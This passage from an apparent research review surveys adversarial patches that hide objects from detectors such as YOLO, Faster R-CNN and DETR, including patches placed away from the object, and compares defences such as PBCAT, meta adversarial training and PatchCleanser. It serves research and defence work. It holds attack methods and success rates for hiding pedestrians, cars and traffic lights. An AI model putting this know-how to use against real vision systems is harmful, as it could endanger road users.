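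The 13.8% comes partly from images in which the patch covered part of an object, because the legal patch could appear anywhere in the image, at sizes from 80 × 80 to 120 × 120 pixels (3.7% to 8.3% of the area). Better evidence of an off-object effect comes from a demonstration in which Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in view of a webcam. It suppressed detections of objects that it did not touch, including moving ones. Its influence weakened with distance. At the side of the picture, it had to be larger to hide distant objects, and it failed to hide those that the detector had found with high confidence. Lee and Kolter give no success rate for the demonstration.

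### Faint patches in the background

Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, confined the attack to the background and made it hard to see. They grouped neighbouring objects and gave each group three initial patches, which split the perturbation budget. Each patch began at a fifth of the object's size, with a gap of at least a fifth of the longest box side, and grew in the direction where the gradient was strongest.

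They limited the distortion inside the patches to the equivalent of a typical change of about 4.5 levels per pixel (on the 0–255 scale) for two-stage detectors and 8 for one-stage detectors. The attack could minimise three losses, separately or together, to lower the scores of true boxes, shift those boxes away from their objects, and raise the scores of false boxes near the patches. The table gives mAP@50 on 2,000 COCO images for four of the 13 detectors they tested.

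| Detector in the tests by Li, Bian and colleagues | No attack | Lower true scores | Shift true boxes | Add false boxes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 62.4% | 50.7% | 51.2% | 50.7% | 41.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 66.0% | 39.9% | 42.0% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| SSD, VGG16 (one-stage) | 48.3% | 36.9% | 31.0% | 26.2% | 24.5% |
| YOLOv2, MobileNet (one-stage) | 46.6% | 35.7% | 26.9% | 23.6% | 22.3% |

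Random noise of the same strength changed the scores by about a point or less. Adding false boxes was the most damaging single approach against the two one-stage detectors but not against Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101. One likely reason is that the attack targets only the first stage of Faster R-CNN, so the second stage can still reject a false proposal. The distortion limits also differed between the two kinds of detector, so the table doesn't show which kind is more robust.

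Li, Bian and colleagues found that patches did less damage the farther they were from the objects, even within the theoretical receptive field. A detector's features depend mostly on the centre of their receptive fields, so its effective reach is shorter than its theoretical one.

Small objects were far easier to hide. For Faster R-CNN with VGG16, the score for the smallest quarter of objects fell from 19.5% to 4.4%, while the score for the largest fell only from 64.1% to 60.7%. Li, Bian and colleagues suggest that a fixed-size window takes in more background around a small object. The gap rule may also contribute, since a patch can be four pixels from a 20-pixel-long object but must be at least 40 pixels from a 200-pixel-long one.

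The faint patches barely worked on detectors they weren't made for. Patches made against Faster R-CNN with VGG16 lowered the ResNet-50 version's score only from 64.7% to 61.6%. An attacker who doesn't know the detector would therefore gain little from this method.

### A test that isolates the effect of context

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) provide the cleanest evidence that a patch can hide an object without touching it, in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They attacked YOLOv2 with a 100 × 100 patch near the top-left corner of 416 × 416 images, covering 5.8% of the image area. For each object category in Pascal VOC, they kept only the images in which no object of that category overlapped the patch.

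They also removed false boxes at the patch before computing mAP, and their main attack lowered only the probability of the target category. A fall in mAP therefore means the patch weakened detections of objects elsewhere in the image.

Patches optimised for each image cut the mAP from 76.0% to 55.4%. A plain white square in the same place left it at 76.3% and random noise at 76.2%, so the drop came from the patch's content, not from hiding part of the background. A universal patch for each category was about as effective on unseen images, reducing the mAP from 76.9% to 56.2%.

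The effect depended heavily on patch size and object category. A 75 × 75 patch optimised for each image left the mAP at 66.8%, and a 50 × 50 patch left it at 73.8%. With the full-size patch, average precision fell by 35 points for trains and by 5 points for dining tables. In KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car, a patch in the top-left corner almost never covered a pedestrian or car. A universal patch there still cut average precision from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for pedestrians.

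These losses are much smaller than those of DPatch, partly because the pixel values had to be valid and false boxes at the patch did not count. They are a better estimate of how much a single visible patch in a corner can keep a convolutional detector from detecting objects elsewhere.

### Attention gives a distant patch a shorter route

Detection transformers, or DETR models, also start with convolutional features, but then process them with attention. Attention compares each cell of the feature grid, called a token, with every other token and takes a weighted average of their contents. A softmax turns the similarity scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others, wherever they are in the image.

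In a grid of 625 tokens with equal similarity scores, each token receives a weight of 0.16%. If a patch raises one token's score by 6.4, that token receives half of the total weight, and an increase of 11 gives it 99%. Quadrupling the number of tokens hardly helps, since an increase of 12.4 is then enough for 99%.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) built an attack on this weakness in *Give Me Your Attention*. An ordinary attack makes little use of the attention weights, because the gradient that reaches the image through them is usually about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the tokens' contents. Their attack adds a loss that directly raises the pre-softmax similarity between all tokens and the one under the patch.

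They used 100 COCO images and a 64 × 64 patch near the top-left corner, covering less than 0.64% of the image. The table gives the mAP of four DETR models. The finer versions have a feature grid with twice the resolution.

| DETR in the tests by Lovisotto and colleagues | No patch | Ordinary loss | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0% | 34.9% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
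| ResNet-101 | 54.4% | 31.8% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7% | 34.7% | 4.2% |

The patch covers about a ninth as much of the image as the one Saha and colleagues used, and does more damage. Lovisotto and colleagues ignored any detection or true box if the patch covered more than half of it. Objects with less of their area covered stayed in the test, so a few of the misses may come from patches that overlapped the object, but these can't account for a fall from 54.4% to 2.1%.

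Many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each token attends to only a few points, whose locations the network predicts. So a patch can't draw the attention of every token simply by becoming similar to them all. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) found that an attack made for ordinary attention did little against Deformable DETR.

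Their own attack changes where the tokens read from the image. In one version, a source patch redirects the reading points to a second patch, whose content causes the errors. Covering about 0.4% of the image or less, the two patches cut average precision on COCO to 0%. Adding more source patches of a fixed size made the attack stronger but also increased the total patch area.

Alam and colleagues tested on only 40 images and spread the patches evenly or at random over each image, without keeping them off the objects. Their results show that deformable attention can let a patch affect distant parts of an image, but not how effective an off-object patch is.

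In a system that combines seven cameras, the attack worked even when the source and target patches were in different camera views. This could matter for vehicles and surveillance systems, because a patch in one camera's view may disturb the system's results for another.

Research from 2026 confirms that attention is still a weak point, but the evidence is not specific to distant patches. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) changed every pixel of an image by up to 8 levels to scramble the attention of tokens inside the detected boxes. This cut the mAP of DINO, a detector with deformable attention, from 56.8% to 1.4%. They describe another 2026 attack on detection transformers, the localized query attack, as an on-object patch.

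*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports a patch attack that uses only the detector's output scores. The attack suppressed detections in 77.5% of cases on YOLOv5, 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on YOLOS, a transformer. These results suggest that transformers are not always easier to attack, but they don't separate patches beside the object from patches on it.

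### Defences that limit context

If distant patches work through context, a defender can try to make the detector use less context. An extreme solution is to run the network separately on each candidate region, as the early detector R-CNN did. A patch outside a region then can't change that region's score, but this is much slower, and Saha and colleagues note that such detectors are less accurate.

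They tried several methods on YOLOv2 that need less computation. In one, they replaced the filters in the later layers with 1 × 1 filters, which can't combine neighbouring positions, so the receptive field stops growing. In another, they trained the detector on images with objects pasted in from unrelated photographs, so that the surroundings became a less reliable clue.

Their main defence, Grad-Defense, adds a penalty during training. For a detected box B with score y, let gᵢⱼ be the total size of the gradient of y with respect to the features at grid position (i, j). The penalty is

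− (sum of gᵢⱼ over positions inside B) / (sum of gᵢⱼ over all positions)

It reaches its minimum of −1 when only features inside the box affect the score. The table gives the mAP without an attack and under universal patches optimised against each network.

| YOLOv2 in the tests by Saha and colleagues | No attack | Under attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.9% | 56.2% | 20.6 |
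| Grad-Defense | 76.1% | 64.8% | 11.3 |
| Pasted objects | 65.7% | 60.4% | 5.3 |
| 1 × 1 filters | 59.6% | 59.6% | 0.0 |

The 1 × 1 filters removed the attack's effect but lowered accuracy on clean images by 17 points. Grad-Defense gave the best accuracy under attack and barely lowered accuracy on clean images, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the attack. Adversarial training on patches left the detector less accurate than no defence, with or without an attack.

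Grad-Defense may fall short because a gradient measures the effect of small changes, while a patch makes large ones. Suppose a background feature z lowers a car's score by max(0, z − 5). On ordinary images z is about 1, so the gradient is zero and this feature adds nothing to the penalty. A patch that raises z to 20 still lowers the score by 15. The features inside the box can also depend on pixels outside it, and the penalty does not limit this dependence. The 1 × 1 filters avoid the first problem because they limit which pixels can affect the output, whatever the patch contains.

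Reducing context can lower clean accuracy, and it also removes information that can reveal an attack. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) detects perturbations by finding predictions that do not fit the surrounding regions or the other objects in the scene, and it generally works better when the scene contains more objects.

### Missing evidence and distant evidence

Training on patches that cover part of an object teaches a network to recognise the object from the part still visible. An off-object patch covers none of the object but adds misleading evidence elsewhere in the image. Learning to recognise a partly hidden object does not necessarily teach the network to ignore that evidence.

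Suppose a detector adds up evidence from regions of the image and reports a car if the total exceeds 4. Nine regions inside the car's box contribute 1 each, and the background normally contributes nothing. The detector can lose any four of the nine regions and still find the car. But if a patch on a distant wall lowers the contribution from that part of the background to −8, the total falls to 1 and the detector misses a fully visible car.

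Occlusion training might even make this worse. When a patch hides part of a car, the road and the neighbouring traffic become more useful for recognising it, so the training could make the detector rely more on the surroundings. This is an inference from the training objective, and Saha and colleagues didn't test it. Their white square shows only that missing evidence plays no part in the attack on an ordinary detector.

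The best counter-argument is that an adversarial patch on an object both hides it and supplies strong false evidence, which the network has to learn to limit. In the example, suppose training restricts every region's contribution to between −1 and 1. A patch on one region of the car then lowers the total by at most 2, and a patch on a distant region lowers it by at most 1. The same limit works against both attacks, and the detector still finds the car even when there are patches on four distant regions.

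Whether training with on-object patches also limits the influence of off-object patches depends on the network. If a convolutional network learns to damp the extreme responses that patches cause, it should also damp them in the background, because it applies the same filters across the whole image. However, a feature's influence on a box also depends on its position relative to that box, so training with patches at the centre of the box may not change the influence of features 150 pixels to the left.

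Training on street scenes with a patch on every object may narrow the gap, because the patch on one car is off-object for the next car. This training covers some distant positions, but not a patch on an empty wall or a scene in which the only patch is far from the only pedestrian.

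## Patch-trained detectors facing other numbers and placements

Four groups have trained detectors on patches, each with a different layout. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, trained a traffic-light detector on patches that never touch a light. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, extended their Vax-a-Net method from classifiers to detectors, using one large patch at a random position. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, added patches from a ready-made set to the training images. Li and colleagues, in PBCAT, placed patches on the objects and cut the patches into small pieces.

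| Method and detectors | Layouts in training | Layouts in testing | Layouts not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues: YOLOv3 | One 64 × 64 patch per image (0.45% of the area), at a random position clear of every light | One patch of the same size | Several patches, other sizes, a patch on the light |
| Gittings and colleagues: Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, RetinaNet | One patch per image, 5% to 25% of the area, at any position, turned by up to 20 degrees | The same | Several patches, patches kept off the objects |
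| Lee and colleagues: YOLOv5 | Ready-made patches attached at random to half of the images | Patches covering 25% to 30% of the image | Several patches, patches kept off the objects |
| Li and colleagues: Faster R-CNN, FCOS, DN-DETR | At most one patch per object, cut into pieces, plus a faint change to the whole image | One square patch per object, or a pattern covering most of a person's clothing | Several separate patches on one object, patches off every object |

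None of the four papers reports a test that splits a fixed patch budget among several patches, and only Metzen and colleagues set out to defend against off-object patches. Li and colleagues ran one test with a patch on every object, so photographs with many objects carried many patches. But the total patch area grew with the number of objects, and each patch covered part of the object it targeted.

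### Training with patches beside the object

Metzen and colleagues wanted to stop an attacker who puts a printed pattern near a traffic light. They trained on universal patches, which are expensive to optimise because each one has to work on many images, and the best patch changes whenever the detector's weights change. Their solution is to keep a pool of ten patches and improve them throughout training. Each training step works as follows:

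1. Pick a patch from the pool and paste it at a random position that overlaps no light.
2. Improve it with three gradient steps on the current image.
3. Train the detector on the image with the improved patch.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one, so that stored = 0.75 · stored + 0.25 · improved.

The patches in the pool therefore adapt as the detector changes, without a full optimisation at every step. Each of the ten has its own target class and step size, so that they do not all exploit the same weakness.

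The attacker knew the detector's weights and optimised new universal patches for 4,000 steps. Metzen and colleagues tried several step sizes, starting points and losses, including a loss that leaves out false detections to focus on hiding real lights. The table gives the result of the strongest attack on each detector, with recall averaged over the classes of light.

| YOLOv3 in the traffic-light tests by Metzen and colleagues | mAP, no patch | mAP, attacked | Recall, no patch | Recall, attacked |
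|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41% | 9% | 47% | 37% |
| One patch, updated with a single step per image | 41% | 26% | 47% | 45% |
| Pool of ten, starting from random pixels | 41% | 35% | 45% | 43% |
| Pool of ten, starting from crops of photographs | 41% | 38% | 45% | 42% |

The ordinary detector lost ten points of recall, about a fifth of the lights it normally found, while the trained detectors lost two or three points. This is direct evidence that a detector can learn to withstand off-object patches by training on them.

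The larger gain was in mAP, mostly from removing false detections. Metzen and colleagues found that the attacked detectors reported lights on or near the patch, and that the patches often looked like traffic lights. Learning that a patch is not a light is a different skill from finding a real light while a patch elsewhere interferes. Only the recall columns measure the second skill, and the attack reduced recall less to begin with.

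The patch in the traffic-light study was also very small. Saha and colleagues used a patch covering about thirteen times as large a share of the image, and adversarial training made their detector worse. The two studies also used different detectors, data and training procedures, so their results do not conflict, but the traffic-light result may not hold for larger patches. Metzen and colleagues varied the patch size only for an image classifier. Trained on 24 × 24 patches, it outperformed the other methods at every size below 40 × 40.

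The patch could also move no more than 512 pixels sideways and 282 pixels vertically from the centre of a 1280 × 704 image. That leaves out about a quarter of the positions a 64 × 64 patch could take, all near the edges. These include the corners, where Saha and colleagues put their patch.

### New patches at familiar layouts

A detector can also fail on the layouts it trained on if the attacker makes a new patch. As with Vax-a-Net, Gittings and colleagues took the training patches from a generator, which turns random noise and an object class into a patch meant to make the detector see that class. They alternated between updating the generator to fool the detector and updating the detector to give the right answer on clean and patched images. The attack aims to create a false object at the patch, not to hide real ones.

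They then attacked the trained detectors with patches made for the original, undefended detector and, in a separate test, with new patches optimised against the trained detector. They also tested a square of random noise of the same size to measure how much accuracy the detector loses when a patch merely covers part of the scene.

| mAP in the tests by Gittings and colleagues | Undefended, attacked | Trained, old patches | Trained, new patches | Trained, random noise |
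|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 3.9% | 33.1% | 5.6% | 36.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 4.5% | 36.6% | 7.3% | 38.9% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 3.5% | 30.9% | 4.4% | 33.9% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 4.0% | 28.3% | 7.9% | 37.1% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 4.4% | 40.6% | 14.9% | 40.4% |

The training looks close to a complete defence against old patches, since the detectors did almost as well with them as with random noise, but most of the protection disappeared against new patches. The number, size and position of the patches followed the same rules in both tests, so the layout cannot explain the difference. Gittings and colleagues suggest that the generator produced too narrow a range of attacks. Testing these detectors with two patches would reveal little, because one new patch already defeats them.

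Lee and colleagues' incremental patch generation makes patches quickly by optimising each on a small random sample of images instead of the whole collection, then drawing a new sample and continuing from the current patch. It produced 25 patches in 113 hours, while the usual procedure needed 49 hours for one. Attack success averaged 60.0% for the incremental patches and 66.9% for the usual procedure. Lee and colleagues then trained YOLOv5 on COCO photographs, half of which contained one of 50 incrementally generated patches.

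Attack success fell from 62.1% to 16.2% on the patches used in training, but reached 58.8% when Lee and colleagues ran a fresh attack on the trained detector. They define attack success as the share of objects the detector misses, including those it would have missed without a patch. Before patch training, the detector found only 59.6% of objects in clean photographs, and a patch of random noise raised "attack success" to 52.5%. The adversarial content therefore accounts for less than ten points of the 62.1%, and the 3.3-point improvement against the fresh attack is hard to interpret.

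The result for familiar patches is also suspicious. The trained detector reached an mAP@50:95 of 75.5% on images with those patches but only 46.8% on clean photographs, and covering a quarter of a scene should not make its objects easier to find. The most likely explanation is that the test with familiar patches reused training photographs, although Lee and colleagues do not say so.

Metzen and colleagues' classifier experiments suggest why training on a small or fixed set of patches is not enough. They trained one classifier against a single patch that changed during training. It classified 41% of images correctly when the attack started from random pixels and 9% when it started from a crop of a photograph. A classifier trained on a pool of 1,000 patches scored 56% and 55% on the same two tests. The first classifier had learned to resist the kind of patch its own training produced.

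### How PBCAT chooses its patch regions

Li and colleagues avoid a fixed set of patches by updating the patch and the detector together. For each training image, PBCAT works as follows:

1. For each object, decide with a 50% chance whether it gets a patch. If it does, draw the patch's centre from a bell curve around the centre of the object's bounding box. The patch is a square whose side is 0.28 times the diagonal of the box.
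2. Compute the gradient of the detector's loss for the whole image.
3. Divide each square into an 8 × 8 grid, average the size of the gradient in each of the 64 cells, and keep the 32 cells with the highest averages.
4. Change the pixels in those cells by up to 64 levels (on the 0–255 scale), in steps of 8, and change every pixel of the image by up to 4 levels.
5. Update the detector's weights, and use the same images again until they have served eight times.

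The method therefore concentrates on the regions where the detector is most sensitive. The patch's position is random because, if every patch sat at the same place in its box, the detector could use the patch to work out where the box is.

PBCAT needs little extra computation because one backward pass gives the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. It takes one pass per update however many objects there are, whereas the four-direction search of Rao and colleagues would take 1,250 passes for a scene with ten objects, by Li and colleagues' formula. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for adversarial training on faint changes alone.

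Because of the computation required, Li and colleagues did not compare PBCAT with earlier patch training, which they describe as designed for classification. But Metzen and colleagues had already trained a detector, and the computation their method needs does not grow with the number of objects because each image carries one patch. Li and colleagues could have compared the two methods, at least on traffic lights.

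PBCAT's training layouts are more varied than a plain rectangle. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 cells out of 64, and the chosen cells need not touch. But the patches are still compact relative to the object. For a pedestrian whose box measures 100 × 300 pixels, the diagonal is 316 pixels and the square containing the cells has a side of about 89. The kept cells cover about 4,000 pixels, or 13% of the box. If an attacker puts one sticker on the person's chest and another at the knees, 150 pixels lower, no training patch on that person can match the layout.

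### Why PBCAT adds a faint change to the whole image

Adversarial clothing covers far more of a person than a training patch does, but training with larger patches made detection worse in tests by Li and colleagues. Using a coarser grid of 16 cells, they doubled the side of the square, and accuracy fell against all the attacks they tested, from 78.3% to 63.4% for a square patch and from 50.8% to 24.6% for a clothing texture. They suspect that large patches with strong changes destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

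A faint change to every pixel leaves the object recognisable and still exposes the detector to adversarial content across the whole image. Li and colleagues also argue that training should cover all positions because an attacker may put a patch anywhere. The faint change matters for off-object patches because it is the only part of PBCAT that is sure to reach a wall or an empty stretch of road. But it is at most 4 levels per pixel, and a detector may ignore it and still react to a printed patch, as with the gradient penalty of Saha and colleagues.

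The ablations show how much each part contributes. The test detectors detect people, and all the attacks are optimised against the trained detector itself. The square patch is on the person, while the repeating texture (AdvTexture) and the camouflage pattern (AdvCaT) cover the person's clothes. The table gives the average precision for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Training of Faster R-CNN by Li and colleagues | Square patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
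|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint changes only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Square patches and faint changes | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Random half of the cells and faint changes | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Cells chosen by gradient and faint changes (PBCAT) | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on square patches alone gave no protection, even against a square patch on the person. This contrasts sharply with the classifiers of Wu and colleagues and Rao and colleagues, and Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that their training patches change pixels by at most 64 levels, so the object shows through, while the test patch replaces the pixels completely.

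Training on faint changes alone worked much better. Adding square patches to that training helped against the square patch but hurt against both kinds of clothing. The combination beat faint changes alone against all three attacks only when the patch's cells were chosen by gradient. Cutting the patch into pieces does not explain the gain, since a random half of the cells did worse than the whole square on two of the three attacks. Li and colleagues did not report results for the gradient choice without the faint changes, so it is unclear how much it achieves on its own.

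Accuracy against the repeating texture was sensitive to PBCAT's settings. It was 43.7% when PBCAT kept 30% of the cells, 60.2% at 50% and 19.0% at 70%. Using 16 cells instead of 64 gave 50.8%, and using single pixels as cells gave 20.4%. The ablation tables also list 63.3% for what appears to be the same detector that scores 60.2% elsewhere, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

### Attacks on clothing that PBCAT did not train on

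In PBCAT's best-known result, its detector scored 60.2% against the repeating texture, compared with 30.5% for a detector trained on faint changes. The attacker optimised the texture on 376 background scenes, and Li and colleagues tested it on 130 others with a computer-generated person wearing it on clothes. Both detectors scored 92.5% without an attack, so the texture still reduced the PBCAT detector's accuracy by about a third.

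This is evidence that training can carry over to a different layout, since the texture covers most of the clothing while the training patches cover a small part of each object. The ten defences Li and colleagues tested that don't use adversarial training, most of which find and remove patches or suppress extreme features, scored 6.0% or less on the same attack.

The gain may be slightly overstated. Li and colleagues used the same three attacks to compare settings for the number of cells and the share of cells to keep as they did to report the final results, and they mention no separate attacks for choosing these settings. With 70% of the cells kept, PBCAT would have done worse than training on faint changes alone. The textures were absent from training, but they may have influenced the design.

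The gain also varies with the detector. FCOS is a one-stage detector that predicts boxes without preset shapes, and DN-DETR is a detection transformer.

| Detector and training in the tests by Li and colleagues | Square patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS, faint changes | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
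| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR, faint changes | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

For FCOS under the square patch, PBCAT is 28.1 points better than training on faint changes but only 4.1 points better than no defence. The repeating texture is still a strong attack on DN-DETR, which has an accuracy of 16.8% under it. Results on one detector and one texture therefore don't reliably predict results on others.

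A repeating texture is the closest of these attacks to several patches on one person, because the same design appears all over the clothes. But it covers a much larger area than a few stickers, so it does not show what happens when an attacker divides a small area among several patches. The detector may also treat a fully patterned person differently from a person with two bright stickers on ordinary clothes.

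Li and colleagues could test both missing layouts with detectors they already have. For the pedestrian in a 100 × 300 box, they could compare one 63 × 63 patch on the chest, two 45 × 45 patches (one on the chest and one on the knees), and one 63 × 63 patch 50 pixels to the side of the box. The total patch area is almost the same in all three. The attacker would optimise the pixels from scratch for each layout, and the score would be the share of people found, so false boxes on the patch would not count.

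The right comparison for the PBCAT detector is the detector trained only on faint changes. If the patch beside the person hid 30% of people from that detector and 10% from the PBCAT detector, training with patches on objects would have helped against a patch in the background. If it hid 30% from both, the benefit of training with patches would be limited to patches on the object.

### Detector defences under two and three patches

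Some researchers have tested detector defences with several patches, but mostly defences that find and remove patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, re-evaluated 11 defences with 13 attacks on 11 detectors, but did not include any of the four training methods above. The closest defence they tested is Ad-YOLO, which trains the detector to recognise patches as well as people, alternating between improving the patches and improving the detector.

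Segment and Complete, a defence from 2022, also uses adversarial training. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, explain that this training is applied to a separate network that marks the patch's pixels, and the defence then fills in that region. Segment and Complete's results with several patches therefore show how well that network finds patches, not how well a patch-trained detector withstands them.

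Zheng and colleagues attacked both defences with one, two and three patches made with T-SEA, a method for hiding people from detectors. The table gives average precision for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector and defence in the tests by Zheng and colleagues | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, undefended | 32.2% | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| YOLOv3, Ad-YOLO | 71.1% | 67.4% | 63.8% |
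| YOLOv3, Segment and Complete | 61.9% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, undefended | 43.7% | 41.0% | 36.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, Ad-YOLO | 73.1% | 69.3% | 65.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, Segment and Complete | 67.4% | 65.6% | 61.4% |

Ad-YOLO kept almost all of its advantage over the undefended detector as the number of patches rose from one to three. Its lead went from 38.9 to 36.7 points on YOLOv3 and from 29.4 to 29.2 points on Faster R-CNN. This is mildly encouraging for patch-trained detectors, but the test was not severe, since the two extra patches lowered even the undefended detectors' scores by only five to seven points.

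The main text does not say where the extra patches went or whether the total area stayed the same. It covers attacks tailored to a defence in a separate experiment, so the patches in this test were probably made for the undefended detectors. Gittings and colleagues' results show how misleading it can be to test a defence with such patches. Li and colleagues optimised the patch against the defended detector, and a Faster R-CNN version of Ad-YOLO scored 39.0% against one square patch, hardly better than the 37.3% without the defence.

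Ad-YOLO also had trouble with unfamiliar patches. When Zheng and colleagues tested it on two kinds of adversarial clothing pattern, it scored 18.3% on AdvCloak and 8.2% on AdvTshirt. After they retrained it on a larger, more varied collection of patches that included neither pattern, the scores rose to 22.4% and 37.5%. On T-SEA patches, which the collection did include, the score rose from 66.6% to 72.5%.

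### Mixed training in the 2026 benchmark

Winter and colleagues tested varied training more systematically, with attacks that change the whole image. They took a YOLOv3 detector trained on COCO and trained it further on attacked photographs from Pascal VOC. The OSFD attack distorts the detector's internal features, which can hide objects, change their labels or create false ones. EBAD makes the detector mislabel objects, and Phantom Sponges adds large numbers of false objects.

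| mAP@50 of YOLOv3 in the tests by Winter and colleagues | No attack | EBAD, strongest version | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained further on clean images | 75.8% | 28.1% | 8.3% | 63.9% |
| Trained on OSFD | 73.5% | 53.5% | 69.1% | 65.4% |
| Trained on EBAD | 68.7% | 66.0% | 49.4% | 64.7% |
| Trained on 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD | 73.0% | 64.8% | 68.9% | 67.4% |

The detector trained on the mixture was the best overall. It scored slightly below each specialist against the attack that specialist was trained on, by 0.2 points for OSFD and 1.2 for EBAD, but much higher against the other attack. It also did best against Phantom Sponges, which was not in the mixture. Winter and colleagues conclude that attacks with different aims, one disrupting how the detector locates objects and the other how it classifies them, complement each other in training.

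Mixing in clean images was less useful. When only 25% of the training images contained an attack, accuracy on clean images rose by about two points, but one detector's accuracy under OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%. Lee and colleagues left half of their images clean to protect accuracy on clean images, which may have reduced robustness somewhat.

The results probably overstate how robust the detectors are. Winter and colleagues do not say they made new test attacks for each trained detector. The detector trained on OSFD scored 73.9% under a weaker attack and 73.5% with no attack, which would be odd if the attack had targeted that detector's weaknesses.

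The mixture contains no patches. Winter and colleagues left patches out of the whole benchmark because their measures of how visible a change is do not suit patches, which are meant to be seen, and they call for a separate standard for patch attacks. Their finding therefore does not show that a detector trained on a mixture of single, scattered and off-object patches would withstand all three.

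## Covering several patches by wider training or by proof

A defender who expects attackers to split their patch budget across several patches can train against such attacks, or can build a classifier whose answer provably stays the same for every layout in a stated set. Training can include any layout the defender can generate, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on what a stronger attacker could do. A proof guarantees such a limit, but the defender has to check every layout it covers.

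### Training classifiers on several patches

Wu and colleagues trained on one rectangle and tested on several stickers, and He and colleagues attacked one of their networks with scattered patches. Neither group trained on several adversarial patches per image and tested on one.

Computation is the main obstacle to training against several patches, because the training attack needs new patches for every image in every epoch. The four-direction search of Rao and colleagues takes 125 forward passes per image with one patch. With four patches, it would take 425 if the attacker moved one patch at a time, and 6,425 if he tried every combination of directions. Training on CIFAR10 involves about five million patched images, so trying every combination would raise the total from 625 million forward passes to 32 billion.

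A faster search would shift all four patches in random directions and keep the move if the loss rises. It would take 50 passes, the same as for one patch, but would try only one of the 256 combinations of directions in each round.

DorPatch can take 1.28 million passes for one image, about 10,000 times as many as Rao and colleagues' search. In the DorPatch paper, He and colleagues expect that training on DorPatch images would defend better against the attack, but they did not test this and warn that it would take a lot of computation. They also cite earlier work that replaces the optimisation with random changes to the training images.

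Much of DorPatch's computation may be unnecessary for training. A defender could stop after 50 steps, drop the terms that make the patch inconspicuous, and leave out the blanked copies, which barely helped against an undefended network. This would take about as much computation as existing patch training, but nobody has shown that such short attacks find layouts worth training on.

How the defender samples layouts also matters. If the defender places four 4 × 4 patches at random, only 0.015% of the layouts fit inside one 8 × 8 square, or about 740 of the five million training images. The network would hardly ever see a compact patch and might be weak against one, even though the possible four-patch layouts include it.

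Mixing single and scattered patches in training would avoid this. The defender could then test the network on two 4 × 8 rectangles placed far apart, a layout that uses the same pixel budget but would rarely appear in either half of the training.

### Two rounds of masking

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) tested two defences that try to remove patches from the image. Against patches of 42 × 42 pixels, robust accuracy fell from 78% to 14% for one defence and from 56% to 13% for the other when the attacker took the defence into account.

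A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no attack within a stated set of layouts can change the prediction on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof, so it is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack in the set.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) obtains certificates by covering parts of the image, and works with any classifier. The defender chooses the largest patch to protect against, then a grid of masks such that wherever a patch of that size lies, at least one mask hides it completely.

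Suppose the patch measures 39 × 39 pixels, 3% of a 224 × 224 image, and the defender wants six mask positions along each axis. The masks must then be 31 pixels apart and measure 39 + 31 − 1 = 69 pixels on each side. This gives 36 masks, each hiding 9.5% of the image. The defence classifies an image as follows:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks in turn and classify the results. If all 36 predictions agree, return that label.
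2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, keep that mask in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second one.
3. If all the two-mask predictions agree with the label from the first mask, return that label.
4. If no label passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

The guarantee applies to a clean image if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. If a mask hides the whole patch, the patched and clean images are identical once it is applied, so the classifier labels the masked image correctly, with or without a second mask.

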